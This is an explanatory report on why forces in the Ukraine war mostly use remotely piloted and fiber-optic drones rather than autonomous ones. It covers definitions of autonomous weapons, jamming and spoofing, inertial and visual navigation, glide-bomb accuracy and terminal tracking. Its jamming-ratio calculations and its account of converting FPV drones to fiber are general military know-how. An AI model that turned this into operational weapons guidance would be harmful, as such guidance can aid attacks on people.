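# Why armies at war rely on simple remotely piloted drones more than on autonomous ones

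## Remote piloting, partial autonomy and full autonomy in today's drones

A military drone is an uncrewed vehicle, usually an aircraft, that carries a camera, a weapon or some other load. In the war that began with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the typical armed drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small propeller-driven craft that usually flies straight into its target. It is remotely piloted, which means that a pilot in a shelter some kilometers away watches the picture from its camera through goggles or on a screen, steers the drone and decides what to hit.

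Software can do some of the pilot's work, and in some drones it does nearly all of it, but most attack drones in Ukraine still have a person at the controls. Ukraine has good reason to want drones that need no pilot, because pilots take time to train, the enemy works hard to cut the connection between pilot and drone, and the army is short of people. Livingstone (2026) reported in February, in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, that front-line units often had only 50 to 60 percent of their authorized soldiers, and that in some sectors at most 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometers of front.

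### The functions of an attack

A drone attack can be divided into six functions. A person or software must navigate to the right area, search it, recognize a target (as opposed to a wreck, decoy or civilian vehicle), decide whether to attack, steer to impact, and confirm what the strike did. A drone may be autonomous in some of these functions but not others. For example, it may fly itself hundreds of kilometers to fixed coordinates but be unable to recognize anything there.

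With an ordinary radio FPV drone, people do all six. A second crew often helps the pilot by flying a reconnaissance drone higher up to find the target and film the result, because the FPV drone's own video ends at impact. The attack depends on two radio signals, one carrying commands to the drone and the other carrying video back. If either stops, the pilot can't control the drone or can't see where it is going.

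Stopping drones is one job of electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to disrupt, deceive or locate an enemy's equipment. Jamming drowns a receiver in stronger radio noise so that it loses the wanted signal. Spoofing sends false signals, usually imitations of those from navigation satellites, so that a receiver computes a wrong position. Spoofing can send a drone that flies by coordinates into an empty field, but a pilot who steers by looking at the road below may hardly notice it. Jamming is the bigger threat to FPV pilots. A hill can also block the pilot's signal when the drone drops low at the end of its attack.

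A link can also fail because of a decision made far from the front. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, a satellite communications service from the American company SpaceX, hampered Ukrainian crews who intercept Russian drones. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) relayed a report that after three days, every mission using the service had failed.

A fiber-optic drone, a type that both armies fly in growing numbers, replaces the radio link with a thin glass cable that unreels behind it. Jammers cannot reach the signal in the cable, so the drone can resist jamming without being autonomous. The pilot still flies it, looks for targets and chooses which to attack.

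Terminal guidance, which manufacturers also call last-mile targeting, automates only the steering in the last stretch of the flight. The pilot flies to the area, recognizes and chooses a target, and marks it on the screen. Software then follows the marked object from one video frame to the next and steers toward it, so the drone can carry on if the link to the pilot drops. If the software slips from the marked truck to the bush beside it, the pilot may be able to correct the mistake, but only while still receiving video.

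With autonomous target selection, people decide in advance where the drone may search, for how long, and for what kinds of object. Within those limits, the software searches, compares camera images with what it learned in training, and attacks without a person approving the particular target.

| Function | Radio FPV drone | Fiber-optic drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Drone with autonomous target selection |
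|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Pilot, by radio | Pilot, by cable | Pilot | Software |
| Search | Pilot, often with a reconnaissance crew | Pilot, often with a reconnaissance crew | Pilot, often with a reconnaissance crew | Software, inside an area that people set |
| Recognize | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot, sometimes with software prompts | Software |
| Choose | Pilot or commander | Pilot or commander | Pilot or commander, before the pilot marks the target | Software, within limits that people set |
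| Steer to impact | Pilot | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Confirm | Crew of a second drone | Crew of a second drone | Crew of a second drone | Crew of a second drone, if one is watching |

Real drones do not fit neatly into these categories, partly because many Ukrainian firms sell autonomy as a module. The module is a compact chip loaded with software, sometimes with a camera, and it fits an FPV drone, a long-range drone or a gun turret on a ground robot. The same airframe can therefore leave the workshop as a plain FPV drone or as one with terminal guidance.

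### What sellers and governments mean by "autonomous"

The most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense. It covers any weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human input. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and count the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch among those who share it. They also point out that the definition is broad enough to include landmines, as well as missiles that home on enemy radar, which have met it for decades.

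Whether a weapon is autonomous in the strict sense does not depend on how sophisticated it is. An FPV drone with terminal guidance is far more sophisticated than a mine, but only the mine meets the definition, because a person selected the drone's target.

Governments also stretch or narrow the meaning of "autonomous". In 2017 the British defense ministry reserved the word for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a standard so strict that the ministry could say it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the wording had a political aim, and the ministry has since softened it. In 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons close to the American one, but added the condition that the system can engage a target in a way that causes loss of life. Lundgren and Wood find this definition too broad as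 well, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground.

Ukrainian law had no definition of autonomy in early 2025, and the armed forces used "autonomous" interchangeably with "unmanned". News reports of "autonomous" operations in Ukraine may therefore describe remotely piloted machines. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces carried out a fully unmanned attack on Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered the machines by remote control.

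Sales terms can also obscure whether a human picks a drone's target. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that "AI" covers so many kinds of system that criticism or praise of one seldom applies to another. Their account of "last mile" autonomy illustrates the problem, because the phrase covers two different products. One is a weapon that makes the final selection of a target itself, within limits its operators set beforehand. The other is a fallback for a piloted drone that loses its link, such as the module from the Ukrainian maker TAF Drones, which the company advertises as staying precise when communication fails or the target moves.

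Manufacturers' claims about training data need the same care. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace makes an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose image recognition was reportedly trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this many frames would make between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film. The comparison is a little unfair, as they partly concede, because well-chosen stills carry far more information than film in which each frame nearly repeats the last. But a buyer still can't tell from the number of frames whether they include snow, smoke or a tank under a net.

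### How much of the attack software performs

*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* is the best overview of what Ukrainian forces had fielded by March 2025. Kateryna Bondar wrote it for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, after dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American drone makers. She found that software recognized vehicles in drone footage, tracked them and steered the last stretch of flight. It seldom handled the whole sequence of finding, selecting and attacking a target, and people still made the decision to attack. She found no system on the battlefield that met the American military's definition of autonomy, which requires that a system can reach its goals with little supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings.

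Software had replaced people most completely in a task outside the drone, the analysis of sound and text for intelligence. Bondar reports that AI replaced 99 percent of the human labor there. A plausible reason is that an analyst can easily throw out a bad summary, whereas a bad strike can't be undone.

By her figures, 10 to 20 percent of attempts to hit a target succeeded with manual control, compared with 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation, which in her usage includes the last approach to the target. She calls this three to four times better, which fits only the top of the manual range. Success meant landing within a "reasonable radius", not on a chosen point of a vehicle, and her study relies heavily on interviews with people who build or use the systems. The gain is large even if these figures are considerably overstated. Yet in 2024, when Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones,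 its forces had only begun to buy 10,000 with AI enhancements, equal to about half of one percent of that output.

In some missions in 2026, software does most of what a pilot used to do, so it is no longer accurate to say that autonomy is absent from the battlefield. The Hornet strike drone is a prominent example. Everyday FPV attacks near the front line have changed less. In February 2026 Livingstone described a front that machines increasingly held together with "the skeleton crews that control them", which describes remote piloting under strain rather than its replacement. That same month, Wood and colleagues treated last-mile modules as a backup for when direct control fails. Swarms, groups of drones that coordinate among themselves, were limited to small experiments when Bondar wrote. In the autumn of 2026 Britain and Ukraine were still arranging access to battlefield data so that companies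 could develop swarms.

### How many drones, and of what kind

Kryzhanivska reported in November 2026 that Ukraine had allocated around 30 billion euros to buy 9 million drones during the year. She links to a news item about Yevhenii Khmara, the defense minister, so the figure seems to come from the ministry. That averages about 3,300 euros per drone, but the total has to cover both costly long-range aircraft and cheap FPV drones. For comparison, the Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity, put the cost of the interceptor drones it funds at under $2,000 each.

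Other totals for roughly the same period do not match. In June a senior defense ministry official said that 4 million drones a year was nowhere near enough, according to Korshak (2026), in *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help*. Six weeks later President Volodymyr Zelensky put production at 10 million a year with a target of 20 million, as Struck-Feshchenko (2026) reported in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. The headline of Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* gives a figure midway between the two. The totals probably differ partly because they count different things, such as what factories could make, what they did make and what the state paid for. All of them also come from people with a reason to impress an enemy or a donor. Ukrainian estimates suggest that Russia's effort is similar in size, with Russian forces using about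 10 million drones in 2026 and perhaps 20 million in 2027, according to 24 Канал's *Росія може застосувати проти України 20 мільйонів дронів у 2027 році* (2026).

The mix of drone types matters more here than the total, and it is shifting. On October 11 the Ukrainian defense ministry announced that its procurement agency had contracted for four times as many drones in 2026 as in all of 2025. Contracts for FPV drones had grown by only 54 percent, while deliveries of them had risen almost 3.7-fold, according to h.ua's *Міноборони* (2026). *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) applies the 3.7-fold figure to drones of every type, and its headline wrongly describes deliveries as production and gives the increase as 370 percent instead of almost 270 percent.

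FPV drones' share of new orders is well under half what it was a year earlier if both contract figures count drones rather than money, but the announcement doesn't make clear whether they do. Khmara's stated priorities also suggest a shift away from FPV drones. The minister wants more drones for deep strikes inside Russia and for mid-range strikes, which target drone crews, supplies and command posts from about 20 to a few hundred kilometers behind the front line. A pilot's radio link is hardest to keep at those distances.

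None of these totals separates piloted drones from drones with onboard guidance software, so the judgment that people still pilot the drones in most attacks rests on accounts from the front and older purchase figures like Bondar's.

### Who chooses, and from what

When armies are said to "prefer" simple drones, it matters who is choosing. The crew flying a sortie makes the best-informed choice, because it knows the weather, the local jamming and the target, and has to live with the result. But it also has the fewest options, since it can only pick from the drones that others have sent.

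Front-line units in Ukraine can choose and order their own items from a store that offers about 1,800, and by November 2026 they had placed orders worth more than $2 billion, according to *What do front-line units pick most* (Mukhina, 2026). Items in stock arrive in about eight days. Units can stop ordering products they find useless, so their orders are a fairly good guide to what soldiers value, within the limits of their budget and what the store stocks.

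A ministry's drone orders reflect more than what soldiers want. Khmara describes the ministry's task as matching the needs of the front with procurement plans and with what Ukrainian industry can produce. Foreign governments also influence the orders because they pay for a good part of them. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine plans to double drone supplies, triple deep strikes* that Washington asked Ukraine in November 2026 to prioritize front-line defense and mid-range strikes over long-range ones, but Ukraine continued its long-range campaign with European support. A large order for one type of drone may therefore reflect what a donor would fund.

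Sometimes a side has little choice of drone because it can fly only what its workshops can make. Early in the war, most Ukrainian FPV drones had 7-inch propellers. Bondar explains that they were easy to assemble and needed smaller batteries, which were easier to get. Units later moved to 9- and 10-inch models because they wanted heavier loads and longer range. The popularity of 7-inch drones in 2022 therefore reflected supply, not what soldiers preferred. Chinese export controls on electronic parts have since limited the choice further.

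Economists infer what people prefer from what they choose, a method called revealed preference, but the inference works only if people could have chosen the alternative. Bondar's figure of half of one percent doesn't show what Ukrainian crews preferred in 2024, because hardly any of them had the option of drones with AI guidance. A crew that takes a plain drone when both kinds are within reach is much better evidence, as is a brigade that spends its own allotment on plain drones when the store lists guided ones at a price it could pay.

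## Jamming, spoofing and the fiber-optic cable

A radio FPV drone is most likely to lose its radio link to the pilot close to the target. There it is far from the pilot's transmitter, close to any jammer that protects the target, and descending toward ground that can block the signal. The best military argument for autonomy is that an autonomous drone doesn't need this link. But between 2024 and 2026, both armies in Ukraine responded to the problem by adopting large numbers of drones that a pilot still controls, through a fiber-optic cable.

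### Why the link fails near the target

Jamming is almost as old as military radio. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues, 2025) traces its first use in combat to the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, when a Russian operator transmitted over the signals that corrected Japanese naval gunfire. Jamming still works on the same principle, which is that a receiver can pick out the wanted signal only if it is strong enough relative to everything else on the same frequency. *Objective 3.10*, a lesson from an engineering course, compares a jammer to the home crowd at a football game, which makes so much noise that the visiting players can't hear their quarterback.

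Power matters in this contest, but distance matters more, because a radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If the pilot and the jammer use similar antennas and both have a clear line to the drone, the strength of the jamming relative to the pilot's signal is

jamming-to-signal ratio = (jammer power ÷ pilot power) × (pilot distance ÷ jammer distance)²

Suppose a pilot sends commands with 2 watts from 10 kilometers away, and a 20-watt jammer stands 1 kilometer from the drone. The jammer has ten times the power and is ten times closer. Because received power falls with the square of distance, the shorter distance alone makes its signal 100 times stronger. At the drone's antenna the jamming is therefore 1,000 times stronger than the commands, or 30 decibels (dB), where each 10 dB stands for a factor of ten. Most of that advantage comes from position, since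 a 2-watt jammer in the same place would still produce a signal 100 times stronger than the commands.

The ratio also changes during the flight. If the jammer is beside the target, 11 kilometers from the pilot, its signal is ten times stronger than the pilot's at the halfway point, 1,000 times stronger with 1 kilometer to go, and almost 120,000 times stronger with 100 meters to go. A link that tolerates a lot of interference can therefore work for most of the route and still fail at the end.

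The pilot can't easily overcome jamming by raising the transmitter's power. Matching the jammer in the first example would take 2,000 watts, and enemy direction finders could easily locate such a transmitter. The drone has even less power to spare for sending its video. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) notes that a small drone can raise its transmitting power temporarily, within the limits of its battery.

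Real links resist jamming better than the formula suggests, mainly because the jammer has to be on the right frequency. A common defense is frequency hopping, in which the transmitter and receiver change frequency together in a sequence the enemy doesn't know. Bluetooth headphones do this 1,600 times a second. The jammer must then find the signal again after each hop or spread its power thinly over many frequencies. But the formula overstates the pilot's chances when the antennas are close to the ground. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, an article in the electronic warfare trade journal JED, uses a standard model in which signals between low antennas over flat ground fade with the fourth power of distance. A jammer ten times closer than the pilot then gains a factor of 10,000 instead of 100.

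Crews therefore spend much of their effort finding out which frequencies still work. In November 2025, Gosselin-Malo interviewed "Alex" for *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (2025). Alex is an analyst who supports pilot training in Typhoon, a special unit of Ukraine's National Guard that works only with uncrewed systems. When a pilot lost control, perhaps ten minutes into a flight, the unit compared the frequencies, altitude and route with those of earlier losses to find a pattern. Alex looked for gaps in the Russian jamming and told the pilots about them. But by then many Russian systems could cover almost all the frequencies, and the hard part was predicting what the enemy would jam the next day.

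A drone's command and video links can fail separately. A jammer beside the target mainly disrupts the commands, because their receiver is on the drone, near the jammer, while the video receiver is with the pilot, kilometers away. The pilot may therefore still see clear video from a drone that no longer responds.

A pilot can lose the drone's video even when no one is jamming it. At the frequencies FPV drones use, the pilot's antenna and the drone's need a more or less clear line between them. Suppose the pilot and the target are 10 kilometers apart on level ground, and a ridge halfway between them rises 50 meters above the pilot's antenna. The ridge blocks the line to anything over the target that is less than 100 meters higher than the antenna. A drone descending at 20 meters per second would spend its last five seconds behind the ridge. Radio waves bend a little around obstacles, so the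 cutoff is less sharp than this, but trees and buildings near the target block more of the signal.

A civilian drone that stops receiving commands usually hovers, flies home or lands, depending on how its owner configured the autopilot. None of these responses would help a drone hit an armored vehicle 200 meters away.

### Removing the radio

An army can deal with a fragile radio link by making the drone autonomous, which removes the need for a pilot in part (as with terminal guidance) or in full. It can instead replace the radio with a fiber-optic cable and leave almost everything else the same.

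Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), based on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers in January, describes how builders convert a radio-controlled drone to fiber. They replace the radio modules and antennas with a spool of glass fiber and a media converter, which translates between electrical signals and pulses of light. The other end of the fiber connects to the pilot's control unit. The drone carries the spool, so the fiber unwinds behind it and lies still on the ground. If the spool were at the pilot's end, the drone would have to drag kilometers of fiber through grass and branches.

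Jammers and ridges cannot block a video signal sent through the cable, so the pilot keeps a sharp picture until impact. The drone also emits no radio signal that could reveal its approach. It can land beside a road and wait for a vehicle to pass. Russian crews often use a fiber-optic model called Knyaz Vandal for such ambushes.

A major drawback of the cable is its weight. A spool weighs more than a kilogram, which the drone could otherwise carry as explosive or battery. The spool also shifts the drone's center of gravity and gets lighter as the fiber unwinds. The Ukrainian manufacturer Heneral Chereshnia told Ukrainska Pravda that a fiber-optic drone is considerably more complex than an ordinary FPV drone, because its engineers had to balance weight, thrust, power consumption and the drone's behavior during an attack. Volodymyr Zinovskyi, who heads TAF Industries, called fiber-optic drones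 in a sense simpler to produce, because they need no radio equipment. Both statements can be true, since a fiber-optic drone has fewer electronic parts but is harder to make fly well.

The cable also limits how pilots can maneuver. A tight turn around a tree or a loop back over the same ground can snag the fiber, and a break ends the flight. The fiber is bare glass, without the protective sheath of an internet cable, and in January soldiers still reported trouble with how it unwound in flight. One manufacturer said the only solution was strict checking in the factory and just before launch. Crews quoted in CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia’s Battlefields* liked how the drones performed but complained of limited range and long preparation. They had also seen spent cable wrap around the wheels of vehicles and stop them. So much of it now lies along the front that Oleksandr Pivnenko,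 the commander of Ukraine's National Guard, likened it to a spider's web, according to Ukrinform's *NG chief Pivnenko on enemy fiber-optic drones*.

The range of fiber-optic drones has grown quickly from a low start. In January 2026 most Ukrainian units flew them 15 to 25 kilometers. An officer in the Khartiia unit of the National Guard said his men had started at 10 kilometers, had reached 25, and were learning to work at up to 50. In November a Chinese company was offering reels of up to 100 kilometers on the Russian market, according to *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026). A reel of that length doesn't guarantee the same flight range, because every extra kilometer of fiber adds weight and the drone needs enough battery to carry the reel that far.

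Fiber-optic drones depend on a fragile supply of cable spools. Winding the spool is the hardest step in production, because one kink, an uneven layer or too much tension ruins it. Russia buys pre-wound spools from China and adapts its drones to fit them. Ukrainian firms had to learn winding almost from scratch. They mostly use homemade machines, which they recalibrate whenever a new drone model appears, and a momentary power cut can spoil a whole batch. A crew commander with the call sign Mukha told Ukrainska Pravda that a vehicle had made three or four runs under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective.

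In the spring of 2026, the Ukrainian defense ministry said that the price of fiber had risen and was fluctuating by a factor of two to six, and that manufacturers with fixed-price contracts were at risk of failing to deliver. The ministry responded by letting contract prices follow the cost of fiber and spools, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026).

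### From Kursk to the whole front

Russia was the first to use the cable on a large scale. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region, which they could supply only by the road from the Ukrainian city of Sumy to the Russian town of Sudzha. Russian crews attacked that road with fiber-optic drones, and a Ukrainian medic who was there recalled that "our logistics just collapsed". Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, argues that these attacks helped make Ukraine's position untenable over seven months of fighting, until its forces withdrew in March 2025. Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk, many of them supply trucks and troop carriers. Sutea calls that ratio unprecedented.

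It is hard to judge how much of this the cable explains. Russia also sent many troops to Kursk, including North Koreans, and an army that depends on one road is vulnerable whatever weapon the enemy uses. Sutea's evidence that Russia concentrated its fiber-optic attacks in Kursk comes from videos that Russian war bloggers chose to publish, and bloggers prefer spectacular footage from a sector in the news. The location of the attacks is better evidence of the cable's importance than their number, because a single supply road is an obvious place to put jammers, and jammers would not have affected a drone controlled through a cable.

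Russia then used the method elsewhere. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research group in Washington, describes in *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* how Russian forces combined fiber-optic drones with glide bombs and long-range strike drones against Ukrainian supply routes. ISW judges that the campaign probably helped Russian troops advance toward Pokrovsk and later near Huliaipole. In September 2025 Russian sources also published footage of the Molniya-2, a cheap strike drone, flying on a fiber-optic cable in the Kherson direction. ISW interpreted this as an attempt to carry out more strikes at longer distances. By November 19, 2026 these drones had become common enough that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser on defense technology, warned about them, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones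 flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

In January 2026 Serhii Melnyk, an officer at a Ukrainian military analysis center, told Ukrainska Pravda that fiber-optic drones made up no more than 15 percent of all drones along the line of contact. Most of the rest must still have flown by radio. The August 2025 subheading in Euromaidan Press' *Russia found Ukraine’s drone weakness* (2025) that called electronic warfare "obsolete overnight, thanks to Beijing" was therefore an exaggeration. The share of fiber-optic drones varied a great deal between sectors, however, and one Ukrainian pilot had the impression that the Russians opposite had almost completely switched to fiber.

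Ukraine was catching up fast by then. Its procurement agency delivered 374,000 fiber-optic drones in 2025. By April 2026, in under four months, it had delivered at least 344,000 more, roughly tripling the monthly rate. In September, *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that fiber-optic drones made up 70 percent of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, so its 70 percent doesn't show that the whole front went from 15 to 70 percent in eight months. The Guard may well be ahead of other forces, since it includes Khartiia, the unit that was already learning to fly at 50 kilometers in January. But several signs suggest that the shift extends beyond the Guard. Fiber-optic systems and multi-rotor strike drones were the two largest groups among the 413 uncrewed aircraft systems that Ukraine's defense ministry approved in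 the first half of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine approves more than two new drone systems a day this year* (2026).

The way units pay for these drones is even better evidence of what soldiers want. Ihor Raikov, who runs uncrewed systems for a Khartiia brigade, said in January that direct state supply met at most about a third of units' demand for fiber-optic drones. Units got the rest through the ordering systems that let them choose for themselves, or bought them with their own budgets and soldiers' own money. The drones are heavy, temperamental and sometimes defective, so soldiers who spend their own money on them must think the alternatives are worse.

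### Why the cable was the easier remedy

A fiber-optic cable carries the same pictures and commands as a radio link, so people still perform all six functions of an attack. A pilot who could tell a tank from a burned-out hull over radio can do it over the cable, and no one has to collect new training data or foresee what the target will look like. A drone that works without its pilot depends on software, each part of which can fail separately. That software must at least take over the steering, and for full autonomy it must handle everything up to the decision to attack.

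In September 2025, Vitaliy Goncharuk, the head of the technology company A19Lab and a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, compared Ukrainian and Russian drones in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. He said Ukrainian industry had concentrated on terminal guidance for FPV drones, while Russia "took a simpler approach" by attaching fiber-optic cable to its drones and building them in large numbers. Goncharuk judged that this worked far better than AI-based targeting, which often failed in unusual cases. He gave no counts to support this, and he was describing FPV attacks near the front as they stood more than a year ago, but the armies' later purchases fit his judgment.

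A serious objection to the cable is that it does nothing about the shortage of people. Every fiber-optic drone in the air still needs a pilot, and Alex of the Typhoon unit said it takes three months or more to bring a newcomer to beginner's level. Autonomy could let one person send out many drones. A commander short of soldiers might accept a worse drone that needed no pilot, provided it worked often enough to be worth launching. But a crew already in position with one target in front of it needs a steady picture, and reducing the number of pilots would not help it.

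Defenders can also counter fiber-optic drones. Sutea lists shotguns, physical barriers, radar and acoustic sensors, and experimental detection systems that use AI. These target the drone itself rather than its control link, so they are also useful against autonomous drones. For now, then, they give the attacker little reason to replace the pilot with software. Distance is a stronger reason, because even a 50-kilometer cable can't reach a depot 200 kilometers behind the front.

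### Finding the way without a pilot

A pilot who steers by the drone's video feed hardly needs satellite navigation, but a drone that flies alone needs satellite signals or a substitute to work out its position. Removing the pilot therefore eliminates a vulnerable radio link but makes the drone more dependent on satellite signals, which are also vulnerable.

Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach a drone. The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometers up, so a jammer 20 kilometers from the drone is a thousand times closer. By the formula above, this gives the jammer a millionfold advantage at equal transmitting power. Spoofing is subtler and, as Yu and colleagues describe, often lets an attacker take over the drone's flight path. Ukraine has built a spoofing system called Pokrova, which has worked well against the long-range Shahed attack drones that Russia launches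 at Ukrainian cities. It covers nearly the whole country, according to the EurAsian Times (2026).

The oldest substitute is inertial navigation. Sensors on board measure the drone's acceleration and rotation, and a computer adds these measurements up to work out how far it has gone and in what direction. It needs no outside signal, so there is nothing to jam. But every sensor has some bias, a small constant error, and adding up the measurements also adds up the error. A constant bias in acceleration becomes a growing error in speed, which in turn becomes a faster-growing error in position:

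position error = ½ × bias × time²

An accelerometer bias of 0.01 meters per second squared, about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, puts the computed position off by 18 meters after one minute, which may be good enough to hit a warehouse. After ten minutes the error is 1.8 kilometers. Because the error grows with the square of the flight time, inertial navigation can carry a drone through a short gap in satellite coverage but can't guide a cheap one deep into enemy territory. Better sensors have a smaller bias but cost far more, which is hard to justify for an aircraft that makes only one flight.

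Visual navigation uses a camera instead. Software compares the view below with stored images of the terrain, or follows landmarks from frame to frame, to estimate the drone's position. Each good match with a stored image removes the error that has built up since the last one, whereas an inertial system cannot correct itself. The Ukrainian developer Twist Robotics lists visual navigation, target detection and tracking, and flight-path planning as the three main components of an autonomous drone. By September 2025 the Czech company LPP Holding had delivered hundreds of drones to Ukraine that fly without satellite signals. Its co-owner Radim Petrash said that people credited the firm with first proving that visual navigation can work.

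Radio jamming doesn't affect a camera, but bad weather can blind it. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, which appears to date from October 2025, describes a test at a training field in western Ukraine. A V-BAT, an American reconnaissance drone that costs about a million dollars, flew to a civilian car serving as the target, photographing the ground along the way and the car from every angle. It sent the images to a D4, a cheap attack drone with software meant to find the car by matching them to the view from its own camera. Shortly after launch, light rain blurred the D4's lens, and the drone flew off course for about 20 minutes. The operators didn't touch the controls, and the drone eventually corrected itself, reached the car and swooped over it a few times.

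The developers can fairly count this as a success, since the software recovered from an error that would have grown without limit in a purely inertial system. But the test involved a parked car and no enemy fire. At 100 kilometers per hour, 20 minutes off course amounts to 33 kilometers of wasted flight, and a truck at a supply point may be gone by then. One flight also can't show how often the software recovers. The rain was light, and the terrain had presumably not changed since the V-BAT photographed it a short while before. Snow, smoke or a few days of shelling would make a harder test, because they change how the ground looks.

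A pilot looking through the same wet lens would also have seen a blurred picture, but would have known it was bad and could have waited, climbed or followed a road that was still visible. The operators in this test chose to let the software handle the problem, but in a real attack beyond radio range they could not have intervened.

### Jamming that stops working

Pilotless weapons that rely on satellite navigation are a poor choice near the front when jamming defeats it, but the record of Russia's guided bombs suggests that the balance can shift within a year. These bombs are not drones, but they have the same navigation problem. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Beyond the front line* (2025), an aircraft releases the bomb from high up and far away, and the bomb glides on small wings toward preset coordinates, using satellite or inertial guidance.

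In early 2025 Ukrainian jamming seemed to be winning against Russian glide bombs. *Russia's Glide Bombs Are No Longer Precise*, published by the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, relayed a *Forbes* report that bombs were going astray along the front and that Russia was using many more of them to get the same results. Inertial drift helps explain the misses, because a jammed bomb falls back on its inertial system, and the EurAsian Times suspects that Russia chose a cheap one. With the bias in the example above, a bomb that glided for four minutes without satellite signals would miss by almost 290 meters, and a dugout can survive a bomb that lands only 30 to 40 meters away.

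That last figure comes from *У 2026 році російські КАБи суттєво збільшили точність ударів*, an analysis of satellite images by the Ukrainian data journalist Drozdova (2026), published by the news site Texty.org.ua on December 1, 2026. A soldier on the Zaporizhzhia front told the site that bombing raids in 2024 and 2025 were little to worry about, and one could go to sleep, because most of the bombs fell in fields. The soldier said the bombs now came four or eight at a time and were far more accurate.

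To check this impression, the researchers counted craters in two heavily bombed areas, one near Selydove in 2025 and one on the Huliaipole front in 2026 (Militarnyi, *Researchers*, 2026). Troops shelter in the belts of trees between fields, and Russian forces often bomb a whole treeline without knowing where in it the dugouts are. A crater in an open field is therefore probably a miss. An image from June 11, 2025 showed 704 craters near Selydove, 285 of them outside fields. That is 1.3 times the roughly 218 that bombs scattered at random would have left there. On the Huliaipole front between May and July 2026, the ratio ranged from nearly 2 to 3.5.

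The researchers warn that the measure is inexact, since they don't know what coordinates the Russians aimed at. The ratio also depends on the landscape, because the same aim produces a higher ratio where fields cover more of the land. If half of all bombs land outside fields, the ratio is 1.6 where fields cover 69 percent of the area and 2.5 where they cover 80 percent. The expected 218 craters out of 704 imply that fields covered about 69 percent of the ground near Selydove, so the ratio there would have been only 3.2 even if every bomb had landed outside them. A ratio of 3.5 is possible only where fields cover a little more of the land. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from the choice of area.

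Other evidence suggests the bombs are less accurate. IntelliNews' *Russia's glide bombs are wildly inaccurate*, from August 2026, cites the analyst Clément Molin, who had mapped 40 to 50 percent of the airstrikes reported each month since March. Around half of the bombs in his data landed in open terrain, and precision ranged from 10 percent in some sectors to 80 or 90 percent in others. These figures don't rule out a large improvement, because a weapon can become much more accurate and still miss half the time. Near Selydove in 2025, about 60 percent of the craters were in fields, but that count isn't directly comparable with Molin's, which includes forests as well as fields.

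Better antennas are a plausible cause of the change. Russia has been fitting the bombs with antennas that combine several receiving elements to tell satellite signals from interference arriving from other directions. The number of elements rose from four to eight in bombs that came to light in March 2024 and to twelve by April 2025, and Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia now mass-produces a version with sixteen. The researchers date the gain in accuracy to late 2025 and early 2026, which fits this sequence. In February 2026 Beskrestnov, then advising the defense minister, described another version of the bomb as allegedly immune to electronic warfare, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia unveils upgraded guided bombs with increased threat potential* (2026).

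In early 2025, satellite-guided bombs performed so poorly that satellite guidance seemed useless near the front. A year later that was no longer true, but the improvement may not last. Between May and July 2026, the bombs' accuracy near Huliaipole fell slightly, which the researchers think may mean that Ukrainian electronic warfare was catching up again.

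## Recognizing a target that is trying to hide

A drone that reaches the right area still has to find a target, and soldiers near the front hide almost everything worth attacking under trees, nets or earth. Software can usually recognize a truck on an open road in good light. Drone makers and soldiers disagree about how well it can recognize a truck parked in a tree line and covered with branches.

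### Following pixels and recognizing objects

The simplest terminal guidance matches pictures. When the pilot marks a truck, the software stores the patch of pixels around the mark. In each new video frame, it searches near the truck's last position for the area most like the stored patch and steers toward it. The truck grows and turns in the picture as the drone approaches, so the software has to keep updating the patch. The Kyiv Independent compares this tracking to the focus tracking in a digital camera. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already comparing the ground below with stored pictures in the 1980s, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), by the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the news site AIN.

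Such software matches only colors and edges and has no representation of a truck. When the truck drives into the shade of a tree line, its pixels darken, and a sunlit bush beside the road may become the closer match. If a branch crosses the truck just as the software updates its patch, the new patch includes some of the branch, and a few frames later the drone may be following the branch.

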